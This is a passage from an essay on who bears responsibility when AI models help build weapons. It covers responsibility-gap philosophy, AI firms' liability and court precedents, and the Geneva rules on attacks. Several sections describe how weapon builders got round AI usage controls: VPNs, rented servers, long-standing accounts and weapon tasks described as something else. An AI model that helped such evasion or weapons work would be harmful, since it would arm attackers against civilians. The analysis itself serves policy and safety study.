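The argument also doesn't apply to the Yemen rocket. It was meant to home in on its target in the last phase of flight, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it would have chosen between targets. The Russian freelancers' swarm comes much closer to fitting the argument, but its builders wanted a machine that could kill people without approval, so they could hardly claim later that they hadn't foreseen it killing somebody.

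A responsibility gap could also arise while a weapon is being developed. Sparrow asks whether a fighter pilot is still responsible for a wrong decision if an AI system misidentified the target on the pilot's display. Engineers who let several copies of Claude write and review their guidance code are in a similar position. They may understand the code less well than programmers who wrote every line, and they may have had no way to find a fatal bug. But they chose to launch something they did not fully understand, which looks more like recklessness than a responsibility gap.

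### Is there really a gap?

Many of Sparrow's critics attack the third step. Artillery shells sometimes kill people the gunners were not aiming at, but the officer is still considered responsible, having accepted that risk by giving the order to fire. Sparrow finds this comparison peculiar. Armies want smart weapons because they are supposed to choose their targets well, so it seems odd to treat them as guns with poor aim. He may be right about the weapon, but this does little to excuse the officer. Someone who releases a machine knowing that it may do terrible things for reasons of its own deserves more blame because it is unpredictable. Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) rejects the third step for a related reason. Sparrow's argument depends on commanders having no control over whether the weapon does harm, and Himmelreich thinks they do have control.

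Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but can't be held fully responsible for them. The comparison arguably supports his critics, because most people readily blame the adults who armed the children.

This reply does not resolve every case. A weapon might reliably tell soldiers from civilians for ten years and then bomb a column of surrendering soldiers. The officer who sent it would have taken what looked like a tiny, reasonable risk. Even a careless officer would deserve much less blame than a pilot who killed prisoners on purpose, so nobody would deserve the full blame that the bombing seems to warrant.

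Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for responsibility in the military chain of command, whose members already answer for different parts of the same operation. One may write the rules of engagement, another clear a weapon for service and a third choose the mission. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. A volunteer can't easily complain of unfair punishment, which answers Sparrow's worry about the officer. But someone who volunteers to serve a murderer's sentence is still not guilty of the murder. The blank check settles only who has to resign and apologise, and Thompson's remark about leaders who take responsibility gives some reason to doubt even that.

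Both proposals also assume an army with ranks and a working disciplinary system. A few freelancers in a rented office have neither.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects more fundamentally that arguments like Sparrow's rest on an incoherent idea. If a machine really makes its own decisions, it is strange that it can't be held responsible for them. If it can't, perhaps the people who built it made those decisions in advance. Sparrow would presumably reply by pointing again to child soldiers, who do seem to make their own decisions without being fully responsible for them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the fourth step by looking for reasons to punish the machine. Sparrow anticipated this, and doubted that a grieving relative would be satisfied to hear that the robot was "suffering" from a lack of oil in its gears.

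Perhaps a gap exists but we can live with it. John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that some gaps may even be welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody, and leaving the choice to a machine may spare people a terrible burden. This is plausible for a hospital with one ventilator and two patients, but much less so for Sparrow's bomber, because taking prisoners was a good option.

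Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that responsibility can be missing in four ways: nobody is culpable, nobody can explain what happened, no institution answers to the public, or nobody feels obliged to prevent the next accident. These gaps are not equally bad. The lack of a culprit is easier to accept if an army can explain the bombing to the soldiers' families and put someone in charge of preventing another. A conviction would be little comfort if nobody could reconstruct why the machine attacked. The law may also close part of the gap, and IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* recommends the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that could do so.

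### When a maker answers for misuse

AI firms mostly face an older problem that other toolmakers share, which is that people deliberately misuse useful products. One traditional answer puts all the blame on the last wrongdoer. On this view, a knife maker is not responsible for a murder because the murderer freely chose to kill. Courts long reasoned in a similar way. The rule is sensible for most knife sales, but a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer shouting threats against his neighbour is surely partly to blame if the customer then stabs the neighbour.

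The more specific a seller's knowledge of misuse, the stronger its duties. Anyone who sells a useful tool can foresee that somebody will misuse it, but if that were enough for blame, nobody could sell knives or programming software. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse in some settings where the model operates a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In tests, the models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. That warning concerned a different kind of weapon, but it makes it hard for Anthropic to claim it thought its safeguards were complete. After publishing its drone tests in September, Anthropic also could not call guidance software an unforeseeable use. Once the company has tied a particular account to a missile, its duty is stronger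 still and it has to act, as Anthropic did by banning the cell.

Sparrow argues that if a weapon's programmers warn buyers that it may attack the wrong target, buyers who use it anyway take on the responsibility. AI firms might make the same argument about their own warnings. It works fairly well for an army that reads the warning and signs a contract. The argument is weaker for a public warning about misuse, because the people who ignore it are the ones the firm was worried about, and their victims never accepted the risk.

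A firm that foresees misuse must weigh how likely and how serious the harm is against how much a precaution would hinder honest users before deciding whether to take it. Anthropic faced this problem when a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of peptides from animal venoms. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also contained starting points for paralysing agents. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this work through by design, because it was meant to keep known weapons from novices. The company concluded that a classifier cannot both allow the benefit and prevent the harm when nobody can reliably tell what a user intends. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

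Anthropic has not drawn the same conclusion about conventional weapons. The difference is defensible, because a firm can feasibly check the credentials of laboratories but not those of every programmer. But it could ask for credentials only for a few narrow kinds of work, such as steering an aircraft into a moving object. This might not stop many weapon builders, since a skilled team could probably describe even that task as something else.

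Anthropic remarks that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user. Screening users by what they say they want will therefore catch amateurs more easily than the experienced engineers who are better able to finish a weapon.

Suppliers further along the supply chain may have better clues about who the customer is. The Russian procurement manager's emails presented the buyer as working in "foreign outreach" for an unnamed research organisation and asked for delivery to Russia. A seller who reads such an email and doesn't ask who the customer is has chosen not to know, and most people rightly treat that kind of ignorance as a poor excuse.

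### "Someone else would have supplied it"

Suppliers of dual-use tools often say that a refusal would have changed nothing, and sometimes they are right. When Claude refused biology requests from customers of one reseller platform, the operator added a feature that sent such requests to a competitor's more permissive model. But a refusal can matter more when the alternative is less capable. In Anthropic's drone tests, switching from Opus 5 to Kimi K3 would have reduced a user's performance only slightly at dropping loads on a stationary mark, but greatly at hitting a car.

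Even when it is true that a harm would have happened anyway, this excuses less than it seems to. In an email discussion of tort law, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that people who wrongfully cause an injury should have to pay compensation unless they clearly prove that it would have happened anyway through causes for which nobody is legally responsible. Suppose a man carelessly burns down a house. He may have a defence if lightning would have destroyed it an hour later, but not if an arsonist was on the way. Wright presents this as a moral position, not a deduction, and acknowledges that some people disagree. A good reason to accept it is that without some such rule, two firms that had each carelessly helped a missile team could both avoid liability by arguing that the other's help would have been enough.

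The rule applies only to someone who has already done wrong. A firm doesn't need the excuse if it took every reasonable precaution, or if it told a rocket engineer something found in any textbook. The availability of open-weight models therefore does not settle the argument about closed ones. If Anthropic was careless, the availability of Kimi K3 does not excuse it, because the people who would have built a weapon with it are themselves wrongdoers.

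The claim is stronger in arguments about future rules. If a user refused by one firm can get equally good help elsewhere within minutes, a duty on that firm alone will prevent little harm, even if the firm deserves blame for ignoring it. Lawmakers would have to bind all the important suppliers or focus on something scarcer than code, such as rocket motors.

### The Yemen case, party by party

The rocket in northern Yemen has no known victims, so the four tests can only show who is responsible for an attempt to develop guided weapons. The table applies the tests to four possible parties. Two of them, the reseller and the sponsor, may not exist, because Anthropic mentions resellers only in other cases and names no sponsor.

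| Party | Causal contribution | Knowledge | Control | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its model wrote guidance software. **Unknown:** whether the cell could have managed without it | Knew that people misuse its models. **Unknown:** when it first suspected this cell | Could refuse requests and ban accounts, but had no hold on the rocket or the offline tools | To prevent such work |
| Reseller, if any | **Unknown** | **Unknown** | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
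| Weapons engineers | Directed the work and fired the rocket | Knew that it was a weapon and hid this | Ran the work. **Unknown:** whether anyone forced them | To build guided weapons. **Unknown:** against whom |
| Sponsoring authority, if any | **Unknown** | **Unknown** | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |

The engineers look most blameworthy on all four tests, though that judgment would change if they were forced to do the work, and it might also depend on the intended target. Building a rocket is not always wrong, and people who would condemn engineers for building one to attack a city may admire engineers who build one to defend it. Anthropic contributed and had some control, but it was trying to stop this kind of work. Any blame it deserves is for inadequate precautions, which outsiders can't judge without knowing how many of the cell's requests it blocked and how quickly it noticed the pattern.

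A reseller's responsibility would depend mainly on what it knew. One relay in Anthropic's biology cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, so its operator may have had little idea what any of them was doing. But Anthropic says the proxy services that Chinese AI laboratories use to reach Claude often save their customers' exchanges, and an operator that saves them can't claim it had no way to find out.

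The sponsor's row may be the most important, because an authority that ordered and paid for the rocket might be more responsible than the engineers. The Houthis are the obvious candidate. According to The Century Foundation, an American think tank, they had nothing more advanced than anti-tank missiles and rocket-propelled grenades when they seized the capital in 2014. It says they have since tightened their hold on the north-west and used increasingly advanced long-range weapons. It would be surprising if three missile projects had gone on in their territory without their knowledge. But this is only a guess about who ran the cell, and an intelligence service could check it much better than Anthropic could.

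### The same case with one fact changed

If the cell had downloaded an open-weight model instead of using Claude, the engineers' row would stay the same, because they would still have known what they were building and had as much control over it. There would probably be no reseller, since nobody needs to buy secret access to a free model. The sponsor would be just as obscure, and the outside world might never have heard of the project.

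The AI firm's row changes most, because the firm would have had no control over the cell and probably would not have known that it existed. Judged only by what it knew and controlled while the cell was at work, the firm would look less responsible than Anthropic. That seems perverse, because a firm could then avoid blame by making itself unable to see how its model was used. The sensible response is to apply the tests to the day of the release, when the firm still had full control and could ask what people in general were likely to do with the model. The result would depend on how capable the model was, what else was already available, and how much good the release would do for honest users.

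If a government buys Claude under contract, Anthropic knows who the sponsor is and has agreed to some military use, so it cannot say that a stranger deceived it. But it may know less about particular uses than in the Yemen case. A missile strike on 28 February 2026 killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. A source had told Reuters that the Pentagon used Claude in its attack on Iran, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Iran* (2026), but Reuters could not determine how.

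An intermediary can make responsibility harder to assign even when its name is public. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that the American forces who raided Venezuela had access to Claude through Palantir. Palantir refused to comment on the claims.

Amodei also said that the use in Iran had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. This argument from control identifies somebody who must answer for the strike, but it doesn't clear everyone else. The Next Web reported that the Pentagon hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of a platform that runs Claude, an average of one every 86 seconds. If officers had about that long to check the software's output, they may have had less control than "final decision" suggests.

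## Holding AI firms to account

An AI firm can stop a customer's weapons work only until the customer copies the code, so any duty on the firm has to cover what it does before then. Most of what firms do now is voluntary.

### What a firm can do about weapons work

An AI firm's usage policy gives it grounds to act against users. Anthropic's policy prohibits designing and developing weapons. The company also limits the countries it serves, and this rule can be easier to enforce because the firm only needs to know where a user is logging in from, not what their code is for. Anthropic cited both rules when it banned a Chinese user working on a torpedo interceptor.

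Users can easily fake their location, though. The Russian drone team sent its traffic through rented commercial servers, and the Russian buyer used a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from. The drone team had also opened its accounts months before it started work on the swarm, so even a thorough check at sign-up would probably have found only freelancers looking for work.

Before releasing a model, a firm can test whether the model follows the policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes trials with clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Other models grade the results, and people then check them. For the most dangerous subjects, the company also works with government bodies to measure how much a model would help an attacker. Its examples of these subjects are cyberattacks, high-yield explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear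 weapons, and do not include drone guidance software.

After releasing a model, the firm can investigate, ban accounts and tell others. In some of its weapons cases, Anthropic also set up monitoring to catch banned users opening new accounts. It passed information to authorities and other companies "where appropriate", and Anthropic decided when that was. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover, but it has no comparable general rule for customers' weapons work. Reporting is a serious step, because an American company that tells its government about a foreign engineer is doing something close to intelligence work and may be wrong about the engineer.

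### Why better filters only go so far

Nuclear weapons are probably the easiest case for a classifier. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, spent a year testing Claude and drew up a list of warning signs. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that caught 94.8% of weapons queries in a trial and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

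The trial was easier than real use would be. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports an overall accuracy of 96.2% on synthetic queries, with no false alarms. These results imply that roughly three-quarters of the test queries were about weapons, whereas in ordinary use hardly any are. If one request in 100,000 concerns a weapon, and a filter wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. The firm must then either pay people to review the flagged requests or block many innocent customers.

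Misses also matter because a user can try again. If each attempt independently had a 5.2% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. But 19 blocked attempts from one account should attract an investigator's attention.

Requests for help with conventional weapons are harder to filter because so much of the engineering is dual use. To catch the Yemen cell without blocking hobbyists and farm suppliers, a firm would have to look at patterns of work over weeks and across accounts. That would probably catch more weapons work, but the firm would have to store and link months of every customer's work, including the trade secrets of civilian engineering companies. It would also have to refuse the zero-retention terms that hospitals and banks like.

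Anthropic argues that introducing an imperfect classifier and continuing to improve it is better than doing nothing. That is sensible, but it leaves open how imperfect a safeguard can be before the firm should be held liable for what gets past it.

### The case for making firms pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. An AI firm seems to fit that description because it sees the requests, at least when customers come to it directly, and can screen them all with one new classifier, while the people living where a rocket might land can do nothing. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has gone further and argued for strict liability for some AI harms, under which a developer would pay even if nobody could prove it had been careless.

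Others stress that the firms had warning. The widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave the gunman. *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting* (Jeff Martin, 2026) quotes the claim that "OpenAI knew this would happen". Anthropic's drone tests would support a similar claim about weapons software.

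Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that companies that build unpredictable autonomous weapons should be liable, because criminal law will rarely hold anyone else responsible. International criminal law requires intent tied to a particular attack, and a commander may have had none if a drone kills someone unforeseeably while out of contact. This is a good argument for holding a company liable if it trained the drone's targeting system, but it applies less clearly to a company whose general-purpose model wrote part of the code. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip, and few people would call Nvidia the drone's builder.

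Supporters of liability also point out that the firm makes money from these users. This is perhaps their weakest argument, because losing a few subscriptions from Yemen would not noticeably affect Anthropic's revenue. Profit matters more indirectly, since a firm that lets almost anybody sign up in minutes earns a great deal from easy access and would lose some of that revenue if it made its checks stricter.

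Courts in negligence cases have long had to decide how burdensome a precaution must be before a firm can reasonably skip it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave the standard answer as a formula. A defendant who skipped a precaution was negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a review team costs an AI firm $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an attack that would cause $100 million in damage by three percentage points. The expected saving is $3 million a year, so it would be careless not to hire the team. But if the reviews also delay civilian engineers' work at a cost of $5 million a year, the total cost rises to $7 million, and the firm could reasonably go without the team. Nobody knows the real figures for weapons work, and much of the disagreement about AI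 firms is about these figures.

### The case against

Makers of general-purpose goods usually reply that somebody else did the harm and hid it from them. Tom Melsheimer, a lawyer for the chip maker Texas Instruments, told a Dallas court in May 2026 that clients were selling lawful products that had somehow ended up in Russian weapons. An AI firm could add that it banned the people who deceived it. It could also point out that before its model's code harms anyone, somebody has to correct it, load it onto a flight computer, build the rest of the weapon, choose a target and fire.

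Both points have some merit, but they fit some cases better than others. An engineer hides nearly everything that matters by asking for a general flight controller, but less by asking how to steer a drone into a moving vehicle.

Liability might also make firms more secretive. David Agranovich of Google already worries that companies will stop publishing what they find, and a lawsuit would deter them more than bad press. Anyone suing over the rocket would first cite Anthropic's account of the Yemen cell. American evidence rules don't protect the report itself, but they reduce the risk a little. A plaintiff generally can't use a later improvement, such as a new classifier, to prove that the earlier safeguards were negligent.

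American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a NASA-run scheme can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule for AI firms could keep voluntary reports out of court while leaving victims free to prove carelessness in other ways. The rule would have to be narrow, or a firm could include its worst failures in a report and claim protection for them.

The objection that a private company should not police the world's engineering is harder to answer. A flat ban on weapons design applies both to an engineer in Kyiv building drones to shoot down other drones and to the team that was planning strikes in Donetsk. If the firm makes an exception for one of them, it is choosing sides in a war. The Pentagon made a related complaint about Anthropic's limits on military use. Liability would probably make firms stricter, because they would pay damages for weapons they failed to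 stop but not for crop sprayers and rescue drones that their restrictions kept from being built. A legislature could reduce this problem by listing the kinds of work that firms must check. Without such a list, a firm facing open-ended lawsuits has to guess what to check.

### Twitter, gun makers and deliberate help

In American law, to aid and abet is to deliberately help someone else commit a wrong. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a lawsuit over an ISIS gunman's killing of 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and had not done enough to remove the group.

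The justices relied on *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a woman who did the bookkeeping for her partner's burglary business. She had to compensate the family of a man he killed during a break-in. On that precedent, a helper is liable if three things are true:

1. The person helped committed a wrong that injured somebody.
2. The helper was generally aware of playing a part in something unlawful.
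3. The helper knowingly gave substantial assistance to the wrong itself.

More knowledge can partly make up for less assistance, and vice versa, so someone who helped only a little must have been more clearly a willing participant. The family met the first two requirements but not the third. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and nobody alleged that the gunman had planned the attack on their platforms. The Court also found no duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using the service illegally.

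An AI firm would find it harder to rely on some of this reasoning. The Court compared social media to email and mobile phones, which carry messages that other people write, whereas a model writes the guidance code itself. This is much more substantial help than hosting a video, and the bookkeeper's case shows that desk work can be enough for liability. A firm that bans weapon builders when it finds them is probably safer than Twitter was on the question of knowledge. In the Yemen case, a claim would fail at the first step because the rocket has no known victims.

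Two years later the Court took the same approach to guns. Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers for supplying dealers who sold to cartel traffickers, failing to supervise those dealers, and designing guns to appeal to the cartels. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (Kagan, 2025), a unanimous Court held that merchants don't become accomplices merely by knowing that some fraction of their customers will misuse the goods. Mexico had not identified the rogue dealers, and the manufacturers sold to wholesalers rather than directly to dealers. The Court concluded that Mexico had plausibly alleged indifference at most.

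Kagan contrasted this with a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court had upheld in 1943. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine a year as a typical physician bought. It offered discounts, pressed for more sales and kept selling after law enforcement warned it. Nothing in the public record shows an AI firm doing the equivalent, which would be to discover the missile team, hear from the authorities about it, and then offer the team a better subscription.

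But an AI firm is often closer to its customers than a gun maker is, because it can see a particular account and close it. If the firm kept serving a customer after an investigator had linked the account to a rocket, its conduct would look much more like the pharmacy's. This gives firms a reason not to investigate, since they can then avoid learning of such links. American courts do treat defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, but simply employing too few investigators is unlikely to count as deliberate avoidance.

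### Carelessness, and the suit against the chip makers

Neither ruling decided whether an AI firm is liable for negligence. Mexico's claims were mostly about negligence, and it had to prove aiding and abetting only because of the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which Congress passed in 2005 to stop people suing gun companies over crimes committed with their guns. The Act still allows some suits, such as those where a manufacturer caused the harm by knowingly breaking a gun-sales law, or where a seller supplied a gun to someone it should have known was likely to misuse it. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stressed that the companies did not win complete protection.

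AI firms have no federal shield from lawsuits like the one gun makers have. That shield suggests that gun makers feared losing under ordinary negligence law, and AI firms may have the same reason to worry. Howe's *Justices reject Mexico’s suit* reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a separate opinion, saw the "core flaw" as Mexico's failure to allege that the gun makers had broken any specific law. A statute that set definite duties for AI firms, as some bills in Congress would, could therefore make later lawsuits easier to win.

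Some courts hold that a stranger's crime breaks the link between a careless act and the harm. Even these courts make an exception when the risk of that kind of crime is what made the act careless. For example, a landlord who leaves a broken lock on a tenant's door can still be liable if an intruder harms the tenant. AI firms would find it hard to escape this exception, because a weapons classifier's only purpose is to stop people who want weapons.

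A recent case about computer chips comes closest to testing such a claim. Five Ukrainians injured or killed in Russian attacks are the victims in a suit against Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser over chips in weapons such as the Shahed 136 drone and the Iskander-M missile. The companies are not accused of supplying Russia directly. Euronews (2025) quotes the allegation that the chips got there through "weak compliance protocols" and too little attention to supply chains.

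At the May hearing, the victims' lawyers argued that export rules require companies to know their customers and look for warning signs. *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026) reports that Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked, "How do we know what ordinary care is?" and one of the lawyers replied, "Expert testimony and common sense." AI firms could reasonably object that this answer gives them little guidance on how many reviewers to hire.

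Fitzwater dismissed the claims on 1 July 2026. Curriden (2026), in *Judge*, reports that federal law did not block the suit, contrary to the companies' argument, but that the victims had failed to show that the companies' conduct caused their injuries. According to the defence brief, quoted in The Texas Lawbook, the victims had not shown which chips were in the weapons that hit them, or that breaches of export rules had anything to do with how Russia got the chips.

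Causation might be easier to prove against an AI firm than against a chipmaker. Chips found in a wreck look much alike, but an AI firm's records may show who asked for a piece of guidance code and what the model wrote. If investigators recovered the weapon's software, they could compare it with the model's output. The victims would still have to show that the builders could not have managed without the model (the uplift problem). The best evidence would exist only if the firm kept records, so a firm that retains no user data or releases its model's weights would be much harder to sue.

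### When the armed forces are the customer

A supplier to the armed forces has an extra defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter co-pilot had drowned after a crash off Virginia, and his father said that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any danger it knew about and the government did not.

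The defence depends on who chose the design and whether the contractor kept quiet about a risk, not on the contractor's intentions. The design condition is hard to meet with a general-purpose model, since the government usually buys a commercial product that it did not specify. The defence would be stronger if officials had ordered a particular change, such as removing a safeguard, and that change caused the harm. It would also help a firm to have told the Pentagon in writing how often its model misidentifies targets.

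Foreign victims of an American strike would face a different obstacle. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, because nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the armed forces direct force in authorised combat. Even if Claude turned out to have contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, the families would probably lose in an American court under this rule.

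### Suppliers who went to prison or the gallows

Courts have occasionally convicted suppliers of goods with an innocent use. The SS used Zyklon B, a pesticide, to murder people in gas chambers. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, the firm that had supplied it to Auschwitz. The prosecution had to prove that the men knew the gas was being used to kill people, but not that they wanted anyone to die.

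The owner, Bruno Tesch, said that the firm had sold the gas only for disinfection. Former employees testified about a travel report in which Tesch had described discussing the killing of people with gas. The court convicted Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, who ran the business when Tesch was away, and both were hanged. The verdicts depended on control as well as knowledge, and the court acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician who had no power to stop the deliveries.

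In a more recent case, a Dutch court in 2005 convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's Iraq a chemical that has uses in the textile industry but that Iraq turned into mustard gas. The court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of Iraq's genocidal aims.

These cases differ greatly from one in which a customer deceived an AI firm. They would be relevant if executives learned that a government customer was using their model to plan massacres and kept supplying it. Even then, the result could depend on the court. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty requires that a helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which is harder to prove than knowledge.

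The difference between knowledge and intent matters in American terrorism law. Lafarge, a French cement company, paid ISIS to keep a factory in Syria running. In 2022 it pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to give terrorist groups material support, a crime that requires only knowing whom one is helping. But in a civil case described by the law firm Freshfields, a court rejected some victims' claims because Lafarge had paid to protect its employees and business, which was not terrorist intent.

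The United States has listed the Houthis as a terrorist organisation since March 2025, so an AI firm that knowingly served them would risk prosecution. The US Treasury can also fine a company under sanctions law for serving a listed group without realising it, although it takes the company's precautions into account. This is one of the few American rules that might require a deceived AI firm to pay, but the money would go to the government rather than to victims.

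### The new European rules

The European Union's revised product liability directive is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not the manufacturer's knowledge or intent. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses.

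If someone in Vienna built an armed drone with the help of an AI firm's model and the drone injured a passer-by, the passer-by would not need to have been the firm's customer to claim compensation from it. The firm also could not reduce its liability by blaming the drone builder, because the directive keeps a manufacturer fully liable when a defect and another person's act together cause the damage.

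The hard part is showing that the model was defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. A model that writes good guidance code is doing what a programming tool should do, just as a sharp knife is not made defective by its use in a stabbing. The passer-by would have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect a model to refuse such work, and that this model's safeguards fell short. That argument is easier to make if the firm advertises its safeguards.

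Under the directive's preamble, mere source code is also not a product, so a claim would have to concern the model, not the program it wrote. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so some open-weight models may not be covered. A victim in Yemen or Ukraine would first have to show that the law of an EU country applied. The directive might therefore cover a drone attack in Vienna, but it was written for faulty products and is poorly suited to hidden weapons programmes abroad.

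### Lawsuits against AI firms so far

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have sued an AI firm over a model's help in developing a conventional weapon or its use in a military strike. The broadest suit against AI firms came in November, when Public Citizen and three other American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want a court to block further work on the most advanced models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by describing AI agents that escaped human control and hacked outside systems. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) emphasises biological weapons and cyberattacks.

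The shooting cases are closer to the subject, though they involve ordinary guns rather than the design of new weapons. In Florida, prosecutors believe ChatGPT advised the gunman on ammunition and on when he would find the most victims. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that the state's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation.

After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, seven victims' families sued OpenAI for aiding and abetting the attack and for failing to alert the police. In September, people who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The attacker's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to the suit covered in Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over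 Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

That flag could matter a great deal for weapons cases. In *Taamneh* the companies were accused of ignoring ISIS in general, while OpenAI allegedly had a warning about one person. If a court finds that such a warning creates a duty to call the police, a firm whose classifier flags missile code may have a similar duty. That duty would be harder to meet in northern Yemen, where the local authorities may have been paying for the rocket, than in a Canadian town, where it is obvious whom to call.

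## Holding weapon builders, commanders and states to account

Suits against AI firms would matter less if courts could reliably punish the people who build a weapon, launch it or order the attack. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of armed conflict, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that existing law already covers these people because, even if a machine picks the target, humans program it and decide to use it. In his view, anyone who programs a drone to attack civilians is responsible for the war crime, and so is a commander who knew or should have known about the programming and allowed the drone to be used.

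Schmitt was replying to campaigners who wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons. He thought they had confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with lawful weapons used unlawfully. A drone that can't tell a tank from a bus may be acceptable over a desert battlefield with no civilians for miles, but not over a city.

If Schmitt is right, using a general-purpose model to write some of the software changes little. An officer still has to know what a drone is likely to do before launching it, whether the code came from a contractor, a textbook or Claude.

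### What attackers have to check

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Attackers may aim only at fighters and at military objectives, such as a tank or an ammunition store. Under Article 57, whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is one of these. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian casualties as low as feasible, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. If it becomes clear after launch that the target is not military, they must call the attack off.

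A pilot circling above a road can look again before firing, but a crew that launches a drone under heavy radio jamming cannot. On its most natural reading, Article 57 requires this crew to check more thoroughly before launch, while checking is still feasible. A twenty-minute flight matters little if the target is a warship at sea, but an empty car park may fill up in that time.

An officer who approves targets that software suggests has the same duty to verify them. Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) that people tend to trust such systems, especially when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as soldiers often are. An officer who approves a list without looking at it hasn't verified the targets. But the treaty doesn't specify how long a proper check takes, and the word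 "feasible" gives a commander in the middle of a battle considerable discretion.

Article 36 of the same treaty imposes another duty, which applies long before any attack. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous drone, the reviewers would need to know how often it mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, and whether fog or jamming makes such mistakes more frequent. This is probably the most useful rule for software written with a general-purpose model, because a reviewer could find a fault before it kills anyone.

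Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results. Russia and Ukraine have joined the treaty. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

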